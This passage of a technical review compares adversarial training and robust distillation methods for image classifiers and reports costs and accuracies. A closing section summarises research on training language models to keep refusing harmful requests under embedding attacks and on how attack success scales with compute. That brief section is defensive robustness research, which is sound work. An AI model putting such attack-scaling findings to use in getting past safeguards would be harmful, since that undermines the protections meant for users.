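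Measured speeds roughly match the table. On one NVIDIA A6000 graphics card, the SAAD paper reports 17.76 passes through CIFAR-10 per hour for ARD, 10.93 for RSLAD and 1.23 for AdaAD. At those speeds, 200 passes would take about 11 hours with ARD, 18 hours with RSLAD and almost seven days with AdaAD. AdaAD was 8.9 times slower than RSLAD, close to the table's factor of 8. ARD should take about as long as RSLAD by the table's count, but it was 1.6 times faster, so details of the code also affect speed.

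Memory limits can rule out a method. ARD and RSLAD needed 4.7 gigabytes, while AdaAD needed 26.8 because it sends gradients back through the teacher, which requires storing the teacher's intermediate results.

SAAD avoids most of AdaAD's extra time with an approximation. It computes the teacher's gradient once, on the unaltered picture, and uses it to estimate the teacher's score for the correct class at every attack step:

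$$\ell_T^{\,y}(x+\delta) \approx \ell_T^{\,y}(x) + \lambda\,\langle \nabla_x \ell_T^{\,y}(x),\, \delta\rangle$$

Here ℓ_T^y is that score, δ is the current change to the picture and λ sets the strength of the correction. If the score starts at 5 and the correction is −1.2, the attack uses 3.8 without running the teacher again. Using this correction raised the speed to 4.83 passes per hour, so a full run took 41 hours, but it hardly reduced memory use.

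### Sharing a teacher among several targets

Training the teacher also takes compute. If the teacher needs ten times as much compute per pass as the target, plain adversarial training of the teacher for the same number of passes uses as much compute as ten single-model runs of the target. The table adds an equal share of this to each target's own compute, also in single-model runs.

| Targets taught by one teacher | RSLAD, cost per target | AdaAD, cost per target |
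|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.3 | 20.4 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 11.4 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 10.6 |
| Teacher already available | 1.3 | 10.4 |

When RSLAD is used to train a single target, nearly nine tenths of the total compute goes into training the teacher. Sharing the teacher across several targets removes most of that compute for each one, but AdaAD still needs a lot because training each new target means running the teacher inside its attacks.

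A teacher the same size as the target takes less compute. Training the teacher takes one run and RSLAD takes slightly more than one, for a total of about two. Zi and colleagues' ResNet-18 was only 0.7 points less robust with a teacher its own size than with a WideResNet-34-10. If nobody has trained a teacher yet, that difference may not be worth the several times more compute that the larger teacher needs.

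*ProARD* (Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab, 2025) trains networks for a range of target sizes together. It starts with one large network that can shrink in width, depth and internal expansion. These choices give over 10¹⁹ possible smaller networks, all sharing the large network's weights.

ProARD first trains the large network alone with TRADES for 300 passes. That network then teaches smaller versions of itself, using RSLAD's loss. The smaller versions vary only in width for the first 120 passes, in width and depth for the next 120, and in all three dimensions for the last 120. Because the teacher shares its weights with the smaller versions, it changes as they learn. This makes ProARD closer to the adaptive family than to ordinary distillation.

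The gradual order matters. When Mousavi and colleagues instead sampled sizes at random from the start, the most accurate ResNet-type target had 13 points less clean accuracy and the most robust one had 14 points less robust accuracy.

Choosing a network for a particular device starts with a predictor of clean and robust accuracy, trained on measurements of 2,000 of the smaller networks. An evolutionary search then uses the predictor to find a good network within a limit on computation.

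ProARD reportedly needs 60 times fewer GPU hours than RSLAD for 50 devices. That ratio is surprisingly high, because it would mean that ProARD's entire training takes fewer GPU hours than a single RSLAD run, although ProARD uses 660 passes and RSLAD normally uses 300. If all passes took about the same time, 50 RSLAD runs would take 15,000 passes, or about 23 times as many as ProARD. The reported ratio may be higher because the RSLAD total counts the teacher's training again for every device.

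The predictor adds to the compute ProARD needs. Testing 2,000 networks of similar size on 10,000 pictures each, with a 20-step attack, takes about as much compute as 750 training passes. If Mousavi and colleagues used that many pictures, the saving falls to about 11 times. That would still be large for someone who needs 50 networks, but someone who needs only one would do better to train it directly.

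ProARD's best ResNet on CIFAR-10 had 87.0% clean accuracy and 54.2% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 86.0% and 52.6% for a ResNet-50 trained with RSLAD. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy was 4.8 points higher than RSLAD's, but its robust accuracy was 0.6 points lower. ProARD's networks also had somewhat more parameters. Mousavi and colleagues tested them only with FGSM and PGD, not AutoAttack, so the evidence for equal robustness is weak.

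### What can go wrong

The results of distillation depend most on the choice of teacher. With a very robust but overconfident teacher, the target can do worse than it would with TRADES. Testing several teachers takes time, and a teacher from someone else may have been trained on images that the target's trainer can't use.

The amount of tuning needed varies more between methods than between families. RSLAD needs little tuning. When Zi and colleagues varied the balance between its loss terms for attacked and unaltered pictures, robustness hardly changed as long as the attacked term had at least as much weight as the other.

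SAAD-C is much more sensitive to its settings. With Gowal's WideResNet-28-10 as the teacher, raising the weight of its term for unaltered pictures from 0.2 to 0.3 increased clean accuracy from 86.39% to 88.13% but cut robust accuracy from 49.72% to 42.65%. Single-model methods also have sensitive settings, including the TRADES weight. If that weight is low, training can produce networks that appear robust under PGD but are not.

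No family is clearly more stable across random starts. In the SAAD paper's ResNet-18 runs on CIFAR-10, standard deviations ranged from 0.06 to 0.53 points for distillation and were 0.14 and 0.57 for the two single-model methods. Guides are harder to judge because the AdaGAT paper reports no repeated runs and the DYNAT paper's repeats were identical.

Helpers improve clean accuracy more dependably than robust accuracy. LBGAT shows this for a large target with a small guide, and the AdaAD paper shows it for small targets with large teachers. If a system mostly handles unaltered images, the gain in clean accuracy may matter more than another percentage point of accuracy under AutoAttack.

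### Choosing a method

If a data set has good generated pictures, training a single model on them is the best starting point for both small and large networks. The evidence is strong on CIFAR-10, where several research groups have found large gains under AutoAttack. It is weaker for data sets that need a generator trained first, such as TinyImageNet, where the gain was small.

For a small network with only the original pictures, distillation is the best choice if a suitable teacher already exists. RSLAD is the sensible method to try first because it takes little extra compute or memory. AdaAD may add a point or two if the trainer has time for a run of several days. There is moderately strong evidence that distillation beats TRADES, but only weak evidence that it beats a single network trained with weight averaging, AWP and its own soft labels.

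If no teacher is available, that single-model recipe should come first. Training a large teacher for a single small target is hard to justify for a gain of about two points. A same-size teacher is a reasonable compromise, though the expected gain is only about one point.

A large network trained on the original pictures also has little need for a teacher. TRADES with AWP is as robust as nearly every other method and requires only one network. When clean accuracy matters more, a small guide is worth trying because it adds only about 2% to the compute. LBGAT's gain in clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 is large enough to take seriously, but AdaGAT's further gain in robustness is too small and too poorly controlled to base the choice on.

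For about ten small networks, using RSLAD with one shared teacher keeps the training compute per network reasonable. For dozens of sizes, ProARD could save much more compute, but anyone who uses it should run AutoAttack on the chosen networks before relying on them.

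## Does the comparison hold beyond small-image classifiers?

Nearly all the direct comparisons between the three families use CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet, with small bounded changes to pixel values. Liu and colleagues tested AdaGAT only on these three data sets, and the 2026 papers by Li and colleagues and by Lee and Chung don't use larger images either.

The ranking of methods can change even between two sets of small images. *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* (2023) trained a ResNet-18 on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Under AutoAttack, the distillation method IAD reached 50.09% on CIFAR-10, three points more than TRADES, but 47.76% on SVHN, three points less than TRADES. Distillation with gradient matching still beat TRADES on SVHN, at 52.51% against 50.74%. The teachers also differed between the data sets, which may explain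 part of the reversal.

### ImageNet: one network at scale

The standard ImageNet training set has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Networks usually process them at 224 by 224 pixels, which is 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR image has, so each attack step takes far more computation.

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) was an early attempt at adversarial training beyond small-image classifiers. The training made networks robust to one-step attacks, but the networks also classified attacked pictures more accurately than unaltered ones. The attack used the correct label to compute its change, and the networks learned to recognise the label from the pattern of the change. Kurakin and colleagues called this *label leaking*.

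Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, made adversarial training on over a billion pictures practical with a two-stage procedure called AdvXL. Their networks are *vision transformers* (ViTs), which cut a picture into patches and process them together. The first, much longer stage uses a one-step attack and, typically, pictures shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels, which cuts the computation to a quarter. The second stage uses a three-step attack and full-size pictures.

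The short second stage raised the robust accuracy of a ViT-B, the smallest network tested, from 39.3% to 52.5% under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 4/255. Using three attack steps in the first stage as well doubled that stage's computation and brought no further improvement.

Wang and colleagues then varied network size, data and training length. ImageNet-21K is a larger version of ImageNet with about 13 million pictures, and LAION-400M and DataComp-1B are collections of captioned pictures from the web. The third column counts pictures processed in the first stage, including repeats.

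| Network | Data added to ImageNet | Pictures processed | Relative compute | Clean | Robust (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | None | 256 million | 1 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L | None | 256 million | 3 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H | None | 256 million | 11 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 3 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 7 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 16 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
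| ViT-L | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 18 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 77 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

On ImageNet alone, replacing the ViT-L with the larger ViT-H took over three times the compute and added only 0.2 points of robust accuracy. With ImageNet-21K and longer training, the same replacement added 2.2 points. The ViT-H also trained against slightly stronger attacks in the first stage, so size isn't the only difference. Still, the pattern agrees with Bartoldson and colleagues' finding on CIFAR-10 that model size and data had to grow together.

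For the ViT-L, the table also shows the effects of new pictures and longer training separately. Adding ImageNet-21K while processing the same number of pictures raised robust accuracy by 1.4 points. Training for about three times as long on the larger set added another 2.2 points.

The largest network, a ViT-g with about a billion parameters, reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. The best earlier result that Wang and colleagues list was 59.6%, from a network with a fifth as many parameters and a twelfth of the compute. The ViT-g also did well under limits it hadn't trained for. Its robust accuracy was 70.4% under an ℓ2 budget, which restricts the square root of the summed squared changes, and 46.7% under an ℓ1 budget, which restricts the sum of the absolute changes. Both results were about 13 points above the best earlier ones.

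Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, later reached 71.54% on ImageNet using generated images. They found that the training loss could oscillate and lead to overfitting, so they changed the training procedure to reduce this. Their lead over AdvXL is half a point, which is less than the standard error of about 0.65 points on AdvXL's score, measured on 5,000 test images.

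AdvXL isn't strictly single-model training when it uses web pictures, because a second network supplies the training targets. These pictures have captions instead of class labels, so Wang and colleagues turn the captions into targets with a text encoder from CLIP, a model that learned from captioned pictures. CLIP has one encoder for pictures and one for text, and each produces a list of numbers called an *embedding*. A picture and its caption should have similar embeddings. AdvXL freezes the text encoder and trains the image network to give each attacked picture an embedding near that of its caption.

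The text encoder is a frozen helper, but it is closer to a way of reading labels from captions than to a robust teacher. It never processes the picture, so it can't show the target how a robust network would respond to an attack. Three text encoders of increasing size gave a ViT-L nearly the same robust accuracy, at 62.2%, 62.2% and 62.3%. The rows with ImageNet-21K don't need labels read from captions, and they also show the benefit of more data.

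### ImageNet with a helper

Distillation has a much weaker record on ImageNet. *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* (2021) tried ARD there and found that training was very slow and did not converge with its settings. The paper's own method, KDIGA, avoids attacks during training. It trains the target on unaltered pictures to match the teacher's outputs and also the gradient of the teacher's loss with respect to the pixels:

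$$L = \lambda_1\,\mathrm{CE}(S(x), y) + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{KL}(S(x), T(x)) + \lambda_3\,\big\|\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(S(x), y) - \nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(T(x), y)\big\|_2$$

S and T are the target and the teacher, and the three λs weight the terms. If both networks were linear around a picture, matching their outputs and gradients at that picture would make them agree at every nearby point. The paper uses this to prove that a perfect student is at least as robust as its teacher. Real networks are only roughly linear, and the approximation gets worse farther from the picture.

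The results fit this limitation. The teacher was an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and the target a ResNet-18. Robust accuracies are under AutoAttack on 1,000 pictures:

| Perturbation budget | Target | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 45.9% | 47.5% |
| 0.003 | 31.9% | 42.5% |
| 0.005 | 19.1% | 35.0% |
| 0.01 | 3.9% | 30.0% |

The target nearly matches its teacher at the smallest budget but has lost most of its robustness at 0.01. The usual ImageNet budget, 4/255 (about 0.016), is larger still.

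A larger target helped only a little. Under a 40-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.01, the ResNet-18 had 9.2% robust accuracy, a ResNet-50 had 12.4% and a ResNet-101 had 12.7%, while the teacher had 49.0%. The ResNet-50 target has the same design as the teacher, so a lack of capacity can't explain the gap between them. A more likely reason is that the target was trained without attacks.

The method also made targets more robust than their teacher when the teacher was an ordinary, non-robust network. At a budget of 0.003, the ResNet-18 reached 25.0% robust accuracy, compared with 6.0% for the vision transformer that taught it. Since this teacher had little robustness to pass on, some of the benefit must come from the gradient term itself.

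The paper's ImageNet tables show that gradient matching is better than ordinary training or ordinary distillation. They don't show whether a teacher is better than plain adversarial training, because they include no ResNet-18 trained alone on attacked pictures.

A method related to the adaptive family does have such a comparison. Generalist trains copies of a network on different tasks, such as classifying unaltered and attacked pictures, and periodically merges their weights. Each copy then continues training from the merged network, so it builds on what the others have learned. In *Generalist++* (2025), a ResNet-50 trained this way on ImageNet had 65.48% clean accuracy, compared with 64.02% after standard adversarial training. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.92 points higher. These gains are small, and the helper is a copy of the target, unlike AdaGAT's small guide. But the results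 show that a second learner can help at least slightly on larger pictures.

### CLIP encoders and a teacher that isn't robust

Many vision-language models use CLIP's image encoder to convert a picture into embeddings for a language model. An attack on the picture can therefore change the system's answers. Retraining the encoder on class labels might protect it, but could also shift its embeddings so much that the language model no longer handles them well.

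FARE, which Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues introduced in *Robust CLIP* (2024), deals with this by using the original encoder as the teacher. The target starts as a copy of it and learns to minimise

$$L = \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}}\; \big\| E(x+\delta) - E_0(x) \big\|_2^2$$

where E is the encoder in training and E₀ is the frozen original. The attack searches for the permitted change that moves the target's embedding furthest from the original embedding of the unaltered picture. Training then pulls it back.

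FARE uses a single loss term to protect both altered and unaltered pictures. The permitted changes include no change at all, so if the largest distance is small, the new encoder's embedding of the unaltered picture must also be close to the original encoder's. The new encoder can then replace the original without retraining the language model. FARE also needs no labels or captions.

By the earlier division, FARE is distillation without a robust teacher. Like LBGAT, it uses a helper's outputs on unaltered pictures, but its helper is frozen, whereas LBGAT's keeps learning. Schlarmann and colleagues compared FARE with TeCoA, an earlier method that trains the same encoder on attacked pictures with class labels, and found that FARE preserved the encoder's ordinary performance better. This comparison tests a frozen helper against labels fairly directly, though TeCoA also uses CLIP's text encoder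 to represent the classes.

### A new domain without labels

A non-robust teacher can also replace labels when a classifier has to work on a new kind of picture. At a workshop in February 2026, Bianchettin, Rossolini and Buttazzo, in *Robust Domain Adaptation through Teacher-Guided Adversarial Training*, presented preliminary results for a method called TgRA. They began with an ordinary WideResNet-34-10 trained on CIFAR-10. A frozen copy served as the teacher, while another copy trained for 30 passes on unlabelled pictures with added noise, blur and colour changes. The loss is

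$$L = \mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big) + \beta \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x+\delta)\big).$$

Apart from the weighting, this is RSLAD's loss with a non-robust teacher. Zi and colleagues had found that a ResNet-18 trained on an ordinary network's labels was less robust than one trained with plain adversarial training, but they assumed in that comparison that the true labels were available.

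The main alternative, TRADES-U, also uses the teacher for the first term but takes its second term from TRADES. The table shows both methods at two values of β, with robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack.

| Corruption | β | TgRA, clean | TgRA, robust | TRADES-U, clean | TRADES-U, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 88.22% | 46.39% | 79.06% | 45.50% |
| None | 12 | 87.89% | 47.47% | 66.65% | 39.32% |
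| Moderate | 6 | 78.19% | 40.23% | 71.66% | 36.02% |
| Moderate | 12 | 77.50% | 41.13% | 61.92% | 34.94% |
| Stronger | 6 | 64.19% | 33.18% | 56.64% | 26.74% |
| Stronger | 12 | 63.16% | 34.18% | 46.70% | 23.28% |

TgRA is much less sensitive to β than TRADES-U. In TRADES-U, as in TRADES, a high β favours consistency over accuracy, but in TgRA the second term is small only if the target also agrees with the teacher.

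The teacher's own mistakes on corrupted pictures still limit the results. In another experiment, the teacher saw the clean version of each picture while the target saw a mixture of clean and corrupted ones. At the stronger corruption level and a β of 6, clean accuracy on corrupted pictures rose from 64.19% to 72.72%, but robust accuracy rose only from 33.18% to 34.79%. In a real new domain, clean versions of the same pictures usually wouldn't exist.

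Bianchettin and colleagues also report that TgRA was more robust on corrupted pictures than plain adversarial training and TRADES with true labels. This directly compares a frozen helper with single-model training, and the result is surprising because the single models had more information. However, all the methods started from a non-robust network and had only 30 passes. TRADES in particular lost clean accuracy early and struggled to recover it.

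A longer run with labels might reverse the ranking. On uncorrupted CIFAR-10, TgRA's best robust accuracy was 47.47%, while the AdaGAT paper lists 55.08% under 20-step PGD for the same design after plain adversarial training. The study also did not test with AutoAttack, and it used only artificial corruptions of one data set.

### Language models

Text is harder to fit into this framework, because words can't change by a small fraction as pixel values can. But a language model first converts each piece of text into an embedding, a list of numbers that can change gradually. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) train models to keep refusing harmful requests when the embeddings are changed by a bounded amount. This takes much less computation than searching for altered wording at every training step. The trained models also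 became more resistant to attacks made of actual text, although this training didn't include any.

The method needs no robust teacher, so it is closest to single-model training. One version, though, compares the model's probabilities with those of a frozen copy made before adversarial training. This copy serves as a fixed reference, much as the original encoder does in FARE.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* that greater size alone did not consistently make models more robust, across three orders of magnitude in parameter count. Larger models did benefit more from adversarial training, and their robustness carried over better to new kinds of attack. But attacks became more successful as the attacker used more compute, and when both sides increased their compute, the attacker's advantage grew.

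This partly resembles the results for pictures, where large networks also need adversarial training before their size makes them robust. The measurements aren't equivalent, because these studies often count how frequently an attack gets a forbidden answer, and no fixed pixel budget limits which texts an attacker can use. Neither study tests a robust teacher or a helper that learns alongside the model, so they don't show whether a small language model would gain more from either than from training alone.
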